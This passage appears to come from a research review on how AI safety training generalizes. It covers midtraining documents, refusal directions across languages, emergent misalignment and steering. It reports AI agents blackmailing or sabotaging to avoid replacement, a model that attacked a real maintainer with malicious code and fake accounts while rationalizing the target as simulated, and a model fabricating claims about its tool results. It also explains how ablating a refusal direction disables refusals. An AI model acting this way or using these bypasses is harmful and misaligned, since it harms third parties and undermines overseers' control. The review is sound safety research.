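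In a separate experiment, the researchers changed the setting of the safety training but not the users' requests. The original tasks were chats with a harmful request and little or no background instruction. The researchers added tool descriptions and more varied background instructions to some of these chats. Although the tools were never useful, the model improved faster on the blackmail and sabotage tests. The improvement was significant but small, and it's unclear whether the tools or the instructions helped, because the researchers changed both together.

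### Different values from the same examples

Training on documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on generated documents about a model spec, a description of intended behavior like Anthropic's constitution. They did this during midtraining, the stage between pretraining and fine-tuning.

The first experiment used conversations in which the assistant expressed preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a broader preference for affordable things or for American things, or only a taste in cheese. One copy of Llama 3.1 8B first trained on documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another trained on documents that explained them by support for America. Both then trained on the same cheese conversations. The first copy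 came to prefer cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on economics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed the same values more weakly.

The second experiment was about safety. The documents discussed a spec on self-preservation that explained why fear of shutdown can distort judgment and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The fine-tuning data were single-turn conversations that followed the spec. In the test, a company's email agent discovered that it might be replaced. It could try to prevent this by leaking secrets or endangering an employee.

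Training on both documents and conversations cut the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3 32B. Neither documents nor conversations alone came close to these results. Training on conversations with written reasoning, based on a method called deliberative alignment, left rates of 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, however, Qwen3 became about as safe without the documents, so the documents' main benefit may be to reduce how many examples a developer needs.

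Li and colleagues also compared specs that shared the same five rules. After training on the rules alone, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted its safety rules to justify a harmful action 20% of the time. Adding many detailed subrules lowered this to 12%, and explaining the values behind the rules instead lowered it to 2%. The specs with subrules and explanations were the same length, so this is a cleaner test of whether explanations help than the comparison of Claude's training transcripts.

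### Positive documents during pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, introduced documents much earlier in training. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, changing only the text about AI. One model was trained on the usual web text, and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the usual text plus about 1% generated documents, which described AIs choosing well in one case and badly in the other.

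The test had 4,174 questions about high-stakes situations, each with a good and a bad option. Of these, 2,671 were based on articles and similar sources, and the researchers had generated thousands of documents about situations like those in this group. The other 1,503 came from a textbook, and the researchers generated no documents for them. The table shows how often the pretrained models chose the bad option.

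| Text about AI in pretraining | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Usual web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most of it removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad AI behavior added | 51% | 40% |
| Good AI behavior added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 40% to 6% shows that the model had not just memorized situations from its documents. But the second set of questions had the same two-option format and covered similar risks. Guessing would give 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text, at 40%, only slightly preferred the good option. The documents may therefore have mostly taught the model which option a good AI would pick.

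Later safety training reduced the difference between the models but did not remove it. After fine-tuning and DPO, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on positive documents chose the bad option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout. The documents did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. Tice and colleagues did not test agents because the models were too small to do the tasks.

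OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a test of the same data on a model the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about good AI behavior (roughly 340 million tokens), a second on the same number of documents about bad behavior, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through reasoning training, including reinforcement learning on math and code, but no safety training, so they were in effect helpful-only models.

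The three copies ranked in the expected order on Tice and colleagues' questions, but their results were closer together than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on positive and negative documents performed similarly, and both did as well as or better than the copy trained on neither. The copy trained on documents about bad AI behavior did best on one benchmark of difficult tradeoffs. The three copies' average scores did not differ significantly on agent tests of covert rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding tasks.

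OpenAI's researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment problems more salient to a model, which could help it learn good behavior later. The documents might also make a model better at noticing that it is being tested. Kutasov and colleagues compared their stories with no documents, rather than with neutral or negative ones, so some of the improvement in the Anthropic results could have come from training on any documents about AI.

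### Comparing the document experiments

| Study | Subject of the documents | Later training | Test | Bad behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude's constitution, and stories | General chat | Agent that could blackmail | 65% to 19% |
| Li and colleagues | A spec on self-preservation | Conversations following the spec | Agent facing replacement | 68% to 5%, and 54% to 7% |
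| Tice and colleagues | AIs choosing well in risky situations | Chat and DPO, with some safety data | Two-option questions | 34% to 9% |
| OpenAI | Same data as Tice and colleagues | Reasoning, with no safety data | Questions, chat and agents | No clear change in agents |

OpenAI's result is consistent with Tice and colleagues', since the effect appeared on their questions and faded on tests less like the documents. It is harder to reconcile with the two studies that did improve agents. Li and colleagues' documents worked best when later conversations demonstrated the same principles, and OpenAI didn't train its models on such conversations. This can't be the whole explanation, because Kutasov and colleagues got a large improvement with only general chat data.

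The content of the documents probably matters too. Anthropic's documents described the character that the model would later play and explained that character's choices. Tice and colleagues' documents were about miscellaneous AIs, some of them fictional, which a model has less reason to treat as descriptions of itself. The agent tests also differed. Both successful studies measured self-preservation or similar temptations, while OpenAI's agents mostly had chances to cheat or break rules secretly. On blackmail, which OpenAI tested without a full agent setup, models trained on positive documents did better than those trained on negative ones.

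In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues found that effects like these can be fragile. They trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who choose trading ships according to a fair-trade charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the pursuit of profit favored the same ship. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples with ones that favored profit lowered this to 13%, though the model still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before.

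Comparing 164 examples with 190 million tokens exaggerates the weakness of the documents, because the 164 covered exactly the question in the test, while the other examples didn't show which motive should take priority. Still, real training data often contains a few examples that reward the wrong thing, and a developer relying on documents would need to find them.

Baines and colleagues also fine-tuned models on only five of the charter's seven rules. Documents covering all seven raised compliance with the two omitted rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The benefit shrank when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them. Google DeepMind's team similarly spent weeks getting no benefit from documents, and its early models could list the intended traits before they reliably showed them. Documents eventually helped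 on most of the team's tests, but the advice conversations were more dependable.

### Judging an attack and carrying it out

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The model had been given a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately allowed internet access and that the safeguards against cyber misuse were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people or organizations.

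In the worst run, the model submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attack caused no real-world harm, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). During the attack, the model described its targets as simulated characters.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, used a simulation to replay the moment before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically summarizes its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to this summary, indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. They then either let the model continue or asked it about the situation.

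With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding a section that told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. Five other models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between what models said and what they did depends on the question, and when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models.

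Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that alignment training may generalize better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they didn't know enough about Mythos 5's training to test this. They also found signs of motivated reasoning. For example, Mythos 5 took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such files. Every clearly invalid argument they found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated. They suspect that training the model to complete tasks had favored conclusions that let it continue.

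Part of the gap may arise because a direct question points out the possible harm, while an agent has to raise the issue itself. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs included any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. When used as training data, advice conversations have the same weakness as direct questions, because the user has usually pointed out the dilemma before the model answers.

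The incident also limits what the blackmail results show about safety in other tasks. Anthropic had used the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* on every production model since Opus 4.5, so Mythos 5, released in June 2026, probably received them. It still attacked a stranger's software project to finish an exercise.

Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 other simulated hacking exercises to see how common the behavior was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did in 32%. Astra usually stated that the results from its tools were fabricated. The other six models tried this in at most 8% of runs, and Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, almost never did. But the later models also suspected they were in an alignment test far more often than Mythos 5, which considered this in only 2% of runs, so the researchers could not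 tell whether the newer models were better aligned or better at recognizing the test.

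## Measurements inside the model

If English safety training changes a model's behavior in other languages, the model probably uses some of the same internal mechanisms for all of them. Researchers can test this by measuring and altering the model's activations.

These experiments can support three claims, each stronger than the last. A model *represents* harm if a simple classifier can tell harmful requests from harmless ones using only the model's activations. The representation *causes* refusal if changing it changes how often the model refuses. It would be a *value* only if it guided the model's behavior in many situations, including unfamiliar ones and ones where causing harm would help the model finish a task.

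### Computing a refusal direction

To find a refusal direction, researchers give a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. They average the activations for each set at the same point in the network and take the difference:

r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Dividing r by its length gives u, an arrow of length 1 that points the same way. For any activation x, the dot product u · x measures how far x extends along that arrow. Subtracting this part removes the direction:

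x(new) = x − (u · x) × u

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose harmful requests average (4, 5) and harmless ones average (1, 1). Then r is (3, 4), its length is 5, and u is (0.6, 0.8). A new harmful request with activation (5, 5) has a dot product of 7 with u. Subtracting 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose dot product with u is zero. The same operation turns the harmless average (1, 1) into (0.16, −0.12), which also has a dot product of zero with u, so the two activations still differ, but not along the refusal direction.

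In English, removing the direction u suppresses refusals, and adding a multiple of it makes a model refuse even harmless requests.

### The same direction in many languages

In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated these tests in 14 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They machine-translated the same requests into each language and tested chat models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi families. Removing the English refusal direction made every model comply with far more harmful requests in the other languages.

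They then computed directions from German, Chinese and Thai requests. Removing any one of these directions raised compliance to around 90% or more in every language where the models normally refused. Adding one brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

Yoruba was the main exception. The three models tested most closely already complied with more than half of harmful requests in Yoruba, and adding the English direction to Gemma 2 only lowered its compliance rate from 58% to 28%.

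This is strong evidence that refusals in many languages have a shared cause, because the researchers changed the activations and observed the effect. It also suggests how English-only refusal training could work in German or Polish. But developers had already safety-trained these models, possibly in several of the languages, so the experiment doesn't show that English training alone would create a shared direction.

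A shared direction doesn't guarantee that a model will refuse. Wang and colleagues found that harmful and harmless requests formed less distinct clusters outside English, and they attribute many failures to refuse to this. Their measurements fit that explanation poorly. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate clusters, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German. It complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba but only 3.5% in German, even though the clusters were less distinct in German.

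### Languages in which models rarely refuse

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, also tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, on Qwen2.5 14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests in each language after each direction was removed.

| Direction removed | English requests | Belarusian requests | Bashkir requests | Tajik requests |
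|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Bashkir | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Tajik | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

The high numbers for Bashkir and Tajik requests are misleading, because the model complied with most of them to begin with. Ivanova corrected for this by calculating the share of the remaining refusals that each removal eliminated:

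(compliance after − compliance before) ÷ (100% − compliance before)

By this measure, removing the English direction eliminated 81% of the few refusals in Bashkir, while removing the Belarusian direction eliminated only 13% of them. Removing the Bashkir direction made the model refuse more often in Bashkir.

Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. Directions transfer widely when they come from languages in which the model usually refuses, but those from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably affect any language. The claim about Bashkir and Tajik is a little too strong. By the same formula, removing the Tajik direction eliminated 63% of refusals in Belarusian and 30% in English, so it must have captured part of the shared mechanism.

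A direction computed from Bashkir may be poor mainly because the model seldom refuses in Bashkir, leaving little refusal behavior to measure. The choice of layer may also matter, since the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one at the layer where the experiment compared them, but closer to it at later layers. Translation errors could also be a cause, because Ivanova checked the machine translations using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three target languages.

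Adding the English direction lowered compliance from 88% to 41% in Bashkir and from 92% to 43% in Tajik. The model could therefore refuse many of these requests, but they usually didn't trigger a refusal without the added direction.

### Recognizing harm without refusing

When a model complies with a harmful request in Bashkir, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three chat models in 23 languages to distinguish these explanations. The models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages but only 43.9% in low-resource ones.

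Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from ten high-resource languages and scored every request by the dot product of its activations with that direction. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had more than an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, compared with 50% for guessing. So the activations contained some information about harm even in languages where refusals often failed.

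However, harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower scores on average, so fewer of them reached the range in which models usually refuse. Two languages' directions can be parallel even if the signal in one of them is much weaker. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* defines a measure that captures this difference:

share retained = (r in English · r in the other language) ÷ (r in English · r in English)

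In the two-number example, the English direction was (3, 4). If another language's direction were (0.6, 0.8), it would point the same way but be only 20% as long.

Adding the shared direction restored many refusals in low-resource languages, although more of it was needed than in high-resource ones. Aziz and colleagues then used a classifier, adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language, to decide when to add the direction and when to remove it. The gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from about 34 percentage points to 54.5. The method therefore repaired part of the safety failure without teaching the models anything new about harm.

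The title's claim that these are "not representation failures" is too strong. The harmless requests were obviously harmless, so a classifier could have separated the two groups by tone or subject without detecting harm. Balani and Panda tested this in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026), using XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. They trained classifiers on a model's activations in English and tested them on translations. The table shows how often the classifier for Qwen2.5 7B scored a harmful request higher than a harmless one.

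| Language | Plainly harmless comparison | Similar-looking comparison |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| French | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Hindi | 100.0% | 93.1% |
| Swahili | 99.1% | 78.6% |
| Telugu | 99.8% | 79.1% |
| Amharic | 97.7% | 56.1% |

A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, showed the same pattern. The classifier did only slightly better than guessing in Amharic, so the earlier result for that language could have come mostly from superficial differences.

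Translation errors may have affected the results, because the study used a small translation model and a single mistranslated word can make a harmless XSTest prompt harmful. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and found that the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well overall, although only Telugu showed a large fall. This makes poor translation a less likely explanation for the fall, but their overlap score doesn't measure whether the words that determine a prompt's harmfulness were translated correctly. The paper also calls its harmful XSTest prompts safe, apparently by mistake, since the benchmark contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.

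Both studies are consistent with models having a weak representation of harm in low-resource languages. The representation may be strong enough to flag a blunt request for a weapon but too weak to distinguish killing a person from killing a computer process. Adjusting the threshold for refusal would help models refuse the blunt request, but it wouldn't help them make that distinction.

### Shared directions for misalignment

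Researchers have used similar methods to ask whether different kinds of bad training data make models misaligned in the same way. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes an experiment by Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), who computed a misalignment direction by comparing a misaligned model with the model it came from. Removing this direction throughout the network lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from two models trained on other kinds of bad data eliminated 90% and 78% of their misalignment.

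Soligo and colleagues showed that misalignment from different datasets depends heavily on a shared direction. But all the models came from the same original model, so the result doesn't show that unrelated models share one. They also found the direction only after misalignment had appeared, so it is unclear whether the direction already mattered in the original model.

Nadaf therefore looked for a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read each response twice, once after an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences between its activations gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped hundreds of times more than random directions would.

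Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random ones left the rate at 27.5%. Adding these directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This is good evidence that the model could already represent a reckless speaker and that this representation can cause broad misalignment.

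But the blocked model also failed to learn the bad advice in its training data, so it may have avoided misalignment only because it could no longer play any bad character. When Nadaf removed the directions from a model that was already misaligned, only 36% of the misalignment disappeared, so the directions were not its sole cause.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of Qwen2.5 3B on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each copy's attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how strongly they pushed activations toward misalignment. The same three heads were among the top five in all three copies.

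Replacing the output of each copy's top five heads with the original model's output cut misalignment from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports copy. Replacing random heads had little effect. The test used only nine prompts and the copies shared a starting point, so the results are weak evidence about how misalignment works in other models.

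### Steering misaligned models back

Steering can also show whether a misaligned model still has the representations it needs to behave well. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open models on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security. Like the OpenAI team that found the toxic persona feature, they used sparse autoencoders to find features whose activation had changed. The training strengthened features for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, and weakened ones for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity.

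Adding a single weakened feature was often enough to reverse most of the misalignment. These results are for models trained on harmful medical answers.

| Model | Feature added | Misaligned answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Assistant describing its role | 22.9%, 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7%, 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5%, 1.3% |

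Copies trained on good answers were misaligned at most 0.4% of the time, so the steered models came close to normal. Steering worked less well on models trained on bad security advice. The features in the table were tested on only eight questions. They were also among the most successful, so the table probably overstates what a typical feature can do.

The experiment shows that single features can increase or reduce misaligned answers. One feature in Gemma 3 27B made an aligned model give misaligned answers 62% of the time, more than any of the harmful fine-tuning did. Random features almost never caused misalignment, but the main control did not test whether they could reduce it. Adding polite uncertainty might make answers sound less extreme without changing much else.

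Features that caused the most misalignment in a normal model were not always effective at reducing it in a misaligned one. So a feature that can cause bad behavior is not necessarily the cause of it in a particular model.

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, found a direction for one good trait, honesty, in the normal Llama 3.3 70B. They compared its activations when it was told to be honest with those when it was told to deflect, using 50 scenarios in which a user asks the assistant about a mistake it made. They then used this direction to steer a copy that training on risky financial advice had misaligned. One method moves activations on the dishonest side to a fixed level of honesty, and the other reflects them across the boundary between dishonest and honest.

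| Model | Misaligned answers | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.0% | 56.3% |
| Misaligned | 40.7% | 46.2% |
| Misaligned, steered to a fixed level | 24.2% | 79.4% |
| Misaligned, steered by reflection | 20.8% | 74.6% |

The honesty score comes from MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Steering made the misaligned model more honest than the normal one but eliminated at most about half of its misaligned answers. This suggests that honesty and the other parts of good behavior overlap but are partly separate, since they should have recovered together if they depended on one direction. The weak correlations between alignment scores in OpenAI's models suggest something similar.

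Herbster and colleagues conclude that harmful fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but their experiment shows only that the old direction still worked. It could have worked even if the model's own direction had shifted somewhat. Steering also lowered the normal model's accuracy on a general knowledge test, by about 16 percentage points with the fixed-level method and about 3 with reflection.

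### Causes and values

None of these directions clearly amounts to a value. The refusal direction works more like a switch for refusal than a judgment about harm, since adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests. A request in a low-resource language can activate some representation of harm without causing a refusal.

The honesty direction is a better candidate because its effects are much broader. Herbster and colleagues also applied it to models playing Among Us, a game in which impostors win by lying to the other players. Steering only the impostors toward honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49% to as much as 95%, so a direction found in conversations about past mistakes also affected strategic behavior in a game. But the researchers had to steer the impostors to get this effect. Unsteered impostors lied freely, which suggests that the models could represent honesty without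 being disposed to act on it.

Nadaf makes a similar distinction between a representation, which predicts and can change a behavior, and a disposition, which persists in situations the model was never trained on. To show that narrow safety training had strengthened a disposition, researchers would need to measure the same representation before and after that training. The representation should then become active in unfamiliar tasks without steering, and blocking it should remove the good behavior in those tasks. The experiments on misalignment come closest to this test, but they measured the effects of harmful training, not safety training.

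## Comparisons of safety with comprehension

A model can't recognize a harmful request that it doesn't understand, so safety training might generalize to exactly the inputs the model understands. If so, a model trained to refuse harmful requests in English would also refuse them in German, which it reads well, but would often fail to in Bashkir, which it reads poorly.

This comprehension hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that a model must understand harmful requests to refuse them reliably. The second is that a safety-trained model refuses every harmful request it understands. Wei and colleagues' experiment with encoded text seems to contradict the second claim, because GPT-4 could read the encoding well enough to give harmful answers. But GPT-4 had to start responding immediately, and it may have begun to comply before it had decoded the request.

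### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches a model the text of a safety policy and trains it to reason about that policy before answering. Most safety training instead shows a model good responses and leaves it to infer the rules behind them. OpenAI used deliberative alignment for its o-series reasoning models, including o1.

The training has four stages:

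1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds the relevant part of the policy to each prompt and has a model write out its reasoning and an answer. It then deletes the policy from the prompt, leaving reasoning that refers to rules the prompt no longer contains.
3. It fine-tunes the helpful model on these examples, so the model has to learn what the policy says as well as how to apply it.
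4. It uses reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning, with scores from a reward model that can see the policy.

OpenAI's published example is a request in ROT13, a code that replaces each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet. The user, who wanted to hide from the police, asked for an untraceable payment method for a pornographic website and told the model not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request and considered that running such a site might be legal, but it refused because it decided that hiding from the police suggested a crime.

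OpenAI reported that the training generalized strongly to out-of-distribution situations. It also found that o1 combined resistance to jailbreaks with willingness to answer harmless prompts better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did, but those models differed from o1 in much more than their safety training. The single chosen example of a model decoding a request and refusing it shows that a model can apply a policy to an encoded request, but not how often it does so.

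Al Sahili found that translating the reasoning in the training data as well as the prompts improved safety. This suggests that reasoning doesn't simply convert any input into something the model understands, since the language of the reasoning should then matter little. But he tested one base model in five languages and relied on an automated judge.

### Understanding a request and answering it anyway

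Models trained to reason about safety still give harmful answers to requests in plain English. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) used seven reasoning models as teachers for six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Some teachers were smaller than their students. Each teacher received a prompt with the relevant policy and wrote its reasoning and answer. The student then trained on the reasoning and answer without the policy. A safer teacher did not always produce a safer student.

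The researchers sampled eight responses to each harmful request. Many requests that had received a harmful answer on one try received safe answers more than half the time, so the students could often respond safely but did not do so consistently. The harmful responses also usually contained policy-style reasoning.

To find out where these responses came from, Pathmanathan and Huang compared each student with the chat model it had been before the training. They fed both versions the same prompt and response and measured how similar their internal representations were at the last token:

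similarity = (h after training · h before training) ÷ (length of h after × length of h before)

Similarity was higher for harmful responses, which suggests they were left over from the original model. Choosing the least similar of the eight responses reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, while choosing one at random changed little. The reductions were 22% to 48% after a further stage of reinforcement learning. The method also lowered scores by 7.6% on grade-school math and 11.4% on general knowledge.

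These student models learned from other models' reasoning and are much smaller than OpenAI's models, which may be more consistent. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) had studied a similar question about ordinary refusal training. It used repeated sampling to test whether models fail on unfamiliar attacks because they cannot recognize them or because they don't use safety knowledge they already have. If a model refuses on a second or third attempt, it must have had enough knowledge to refuse.

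### Refusal rates in released models

Released models refuse harmful requests much less often in languages with little text on the web. Aziz and colleagues sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, classing those with more than 1% each as high-resource and those with less than 0.1% as low-resource. The table shows the refusal rates of three chat models.

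| Model | High-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 28.8% |

In the seven languages between these groups, which include Korean, Thai and Hindi, the models refused 78.9% of harmful requests on average. The comprehension hypothesis predicts roughly this gradual decline. But some of the responses in Khmer or Amharic that weren't refusals may have been garbled text rather than helpful answers.

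The models also differ for reasons that their developers haven't disclosed. Gemma may refuse more often in Yoruba and Burmese because it understands them better, or because Google included them in its safety training. Aziz and colleagues used Common Crawl because developers usually don't publish the mix of languages in their pretraining data, but a language's share of the web is only a rough guide to how well a given model understands it. OpenAI's system card for o1 lists safety and multilingual evaluations separately. To test the hypothesis, a developer would need to report refusals and ability in the same languages, and say which of those languages the safety data covered.

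A difference between Korean and Thai suggests that the safety data matter. In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often released models gave harmful answers before any further training. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 37% of requests in Korean and 17% in Thai on one benchmark, and to 48% and 27% on another. Aziz and colleagues classify the two languages as having similar shares of the web, but of the two, Meta officially supports only Thai. In Qwen2.5 7B, the rates for the two languages differed by only two percentage points on each benchmark. The most likely explanation is that Meta gave Thai more attention in training, though this could have improved Llama's Thai as well as its safety in Thai.

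Better comprehension can also make a model easier to attack. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) tested six models in ten languages. The models were safer in high-resource languages when harmful requests were stated plainly, but more vulnerable in those languages when the requests were put inside jailbreaks. A model has to understand an elaborate prompt for the jailbreak to work. Similarly, GPT-3.5 Turbo was safe from encoded requests mostly because it couldn't read them.

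### Crude and fine comprehension

How well a model needs to understand a language depends on the request. It may need only a few familiar words to recognize a blunt request for a bomb, but it has to understand more of the sentence to tell a question about killing weeds from one about killing a neighbor.

Balani and Panda's results fit this. They measured how often the Qwen2.5 7B classifier ranked a harmful request above a harmless one. When they replaced plainly harmless prompts with harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, that rate fell by an average of 1.7 percentage points in high-resource languages and 27.6 in low-resource languages.

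The two comparisons also worked best at different depths in the network. In Aya Expanse 8B, which has 32 layers, the classifier best separated harmful requests from plainly harmless ones at layer 3, and from similar-looking harmless ones at layer 20. Early layers mostly represent words and simple patterns, so the easier comparison probably required little understanding.

Part of the problem in low-resource languages may be how models divide up words. A model's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, usually has few whole words from these languages, so it breaks their words into fragments. For each word of the English originals, Qwen needed about one token in Mandarin but eight in Telugu. Languages with more fragments tended to have larger drops, though the correlation was statistically significant only in Aya. Hindi is an exception. Qwen splits it about as finely as Amharic, but the drop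 was only 6.9 points in Hindi, compared with 41.6 in Amharic. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda couldn't separate the effect of fragmentation from that of having little training text.

Aziz and colleagues' results are more encouraging for blunt requests. They built a classifier from high-resource languages, adjusted it with a few examples from one low-resource language, and tested it on others. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the version for Gemma averaged 0.912 on the language that supplied the examples and 0.908 on the other low-resource languages. A few Swahili examples can't teach a model Khmer, so the adjustment must have corrected something the two languages share, such as a harm signal too weak to trigger a refusal. The result was less clear in Qwen (0.843 and 0.792) and much less clear in Llama (0.804 and 0.628).

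### Four African languages

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* tested whether models understand harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili but fail to refuse them. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English prompts, then wrote a second version of each to fit the local culture. The researchers compared the models' internal response to harm in each language with the refusal direction in English.

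Most combinations of model and language retained less than 10% of the English signal, and several showed a slight signal in the opposite direction. The exception was Llama in Swahili, which retained about 27%. Native speakers also judged that Llama refused better in Swahili than in the other three languages.

The paper has a weaker case that models understood the requests. It reports similarities of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 would mean an identical direction, and suggests that models represent the harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal. But these figures compare the literal and localized prompts within one language, and don't compare either set with English. The paper also measured both sets against the same safe prompts, so their directions could be similar merely because the two sets shared topics and vocabulary.

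The native speakers' assessments suggest poor comprehension in many cases. They rated Mistral's understanding as weak in all four languages, and Qwen2.5 often produced corrupted text in Amharic. The average probability that a model would begin its response with a standard refusal was also only about 1%, but this measure does not count refusals that are worded differently or written in an unexpected language, and garbled writing would lower it too.

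Some models also appear to understand harmful requests without refusing them. In one published example, Mistral complied with a harmful request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. AfriqueQwen, a model adapted to African languages, understood Hausa and Swahili relatively well, but its safety was inconsistent and it often followed harmful instructions even in English. The adaptation may have improved its ability in African languages while weakening its tendency to refuse.

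### Safety training at the semantic bottleneck

*LASA* tests more directly whether refusal lags behind understanding. Yang and colleagues trained models on safety data in English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages. They argue that models understand meaning across languages, but that ordinary safety training ties refusal to the languages in its data.

Their method starts by finding the layer where a request's meaning matters most and its language least. They represented the same requests in several languages and grouped the representations in two ways, once by request and once by language. For each representation, a silhouette score measures how well it fits its group:

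score = (b − a) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

Here a is the average distance to other members of the same group, and b is the average distance to the nearest other group. If a is 2 and b is 5, the score is 0.6. Yang and colleagues chose the layer where

average score when grouped by request − average score when grouped by language

was largest, and called it the semantic bottleneck. In Llama 3.1 8B it lies in the middle of the network. Earlier layers separate the languages, and so do later ones, as the model prepares to write in one of them.

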